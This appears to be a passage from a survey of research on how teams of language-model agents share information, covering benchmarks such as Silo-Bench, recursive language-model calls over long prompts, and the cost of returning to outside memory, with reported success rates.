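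A fixed procedure helped more than any of the instructions. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason the leading choice might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed.

*PACE* (2026) states the condition under which talking can add information at all. If X₁ to X_K are the agents' private parts of the evidence and X_shared is what all of them have, communication adds nothing when

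I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0.

Agents who all read the same prompt may correct each other's mistakes, but they have no new facts to offer. When some agents have relevant information that others lack, communication can help, but the agents still have to disclose their evidence and interpret it correctly. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent saw a wide context and sent short messages to another that had to act. The messages helped when the second agent's own view lacked useful information. When its view was already informative, their effect depended on how that agent was set up.

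### Teams of up to 100 agents

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests designed with communication complexity in mind. It divides the input for 30 programming problems equally among 2 to 100 agents, which choose what to send and to whom. In the easiest group of problems, such as finding a maximum, each agent can report one short result to a collector. In the middle group, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. In the hardest group, which includes sorting, matrix multiplication and deciding whether a graph is connected, any agent may need information from any other.

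Liu and colleagues also gave the whole input to a single agent. The input grows with the size of the team, so the single agent's task gets harder too. These are the success rates for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, in per cent.

| Size of team | Easiest group, one agent | Easiest group, team | Hardest group, one agent | Hardest group, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
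| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

In the first row, two agents succeeded only about half as often as one agent on the hardest problems. A limit on communication can't explain this, because one agent could read the whole input, so the two could have sent each other their halves. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better on average, but its success rate on the hardest problems also fell to zero with 50 or more agents.

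Liu and colleagues' classification of the logs suggests that agents have at least as much trouble gathering information as combining it, although the paper concludes that they gather enough but can't combine it. In 37% of the classified runs, at least one agent answered before hearing from enough others. In one run, an agent answered after contacting 28 of the 100 agents. The agents submitted different answers in about 30% of runs, and an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly in 29%, with some runs counted in more than one of these groups.

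In one problem, 100 agents had to compute the bitwise XOR of all their numbers, which is the parity of the bits in each binary position. They submitted 12 different answers, ranging from 42 to 238. If all the numbers were below 256, as those answers suggest, each agent needed to report only eight bits. In communication theory, this is among the easiest problems to divide, but the agents still have to make sure that every report arrives exactly once and that they all accept the same result.

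In many teams, the models spontaneously sent their results to one collector. This worked for finding a maximum but worsened performance on the hardest problems, because the collector, like a very wide node in a tree, had too much to process.

### Recursive calls over a long prompt

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues avoid some of these problems because the root model chooses what each sub-call reads and can make further calls. The prompt stays in a programming environment, so the input does not have to be divided before the question is known. Code collects the sub-calls' answers without copying them all into the root model's context.

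A task that involves comparing nearly all pairs of entries can require a lot of work but little communication. With 1,000 entries, there are 499,500 pairs. If each comparison depends only on the two entries' categories, 1,000 sub-calls can each return one short label, and a program can compare the labels. In some runs of one such test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder labelled entries line by line through sub-calls. Without sub-calls, it had to guess the categories from keywords.

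GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on this test when it read the prompts directly. The prompts had about 32,000 tokens and GPT-5 can read 272,000 at once, so a lack of context space doesn't explain the score. An agent that repeatedly summarised the text also scored 0.1. A summary written without considering the pairs can easily omit details needed to judge them, such as the probabilities in the connector example.

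Extra levels of calls helped GPT-5 on this test but not Qwen3-Coder, which scored 23.1 with one level and 21.1 with three. On the related test where the work grows in proportion to the list, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues found that it often wrote code with syntax errors, and there are more places for such errors to occur in a deeper tree.

Storing the prompt outside the model accounted for most of the improvement on text too long for any single context. On questions about 1,000 documents, the input totalled 6 to 11 million tokens, which was too long for GPT-5 to read directly. GPT-5 scored 88.0 with the programming environment and no sub-calls, and adding one level of sub-calls raised this only to 91.3. Each question depended on a few documents, so the main task was finding them.

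Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 on long problems made of parts that depend on each other. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% when the prompt also explained how to divide the problems. In mathematics, recursion without that advice cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with it gave 32.0%. The same model could therefore carry out a good division much better than it could find one. John Wentworth had raised the same difficulty about people in HCH.

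*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated two of the recursive tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of recursion again helped with complex reasoning. On simple lookups it did worse than a direct reading, because the models made needless sub-calls and sometimes failed to follow the required format.

### What it costs to keep returning to memory

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, instead measure the traffic between a model's limited context and an outside memory. If each step of a 100-step task needs only the previous step's result, a system can pass on one result at a time, or about 100 in all. A system that resends the whole history at every step passes on about 5,000.

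The way a model reads its memory also affects how much work it must do. A model that can open any entry directly needs 100 reads to follow 100 references through a table of 1,000 entries. A model that has to scroll through the table, and reads only the entries that references lead it to, must scroll past at least 1,171 entries on average. In general, Zhao and colleagues prove that this average is at least 3kn/256 for k references and n entries, as long as k is at most n/4. Both models read the same information, so counting the bits they need would not reveal the difference.

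In another test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved chains of mathematics problems. Solving a whole chain in one call took much less input than working step by step, but the answers were less reliable. Dividing the work can therefore be worthwhile even for a strong model that has the whole problem in front of it and whose context and messages are large enough.
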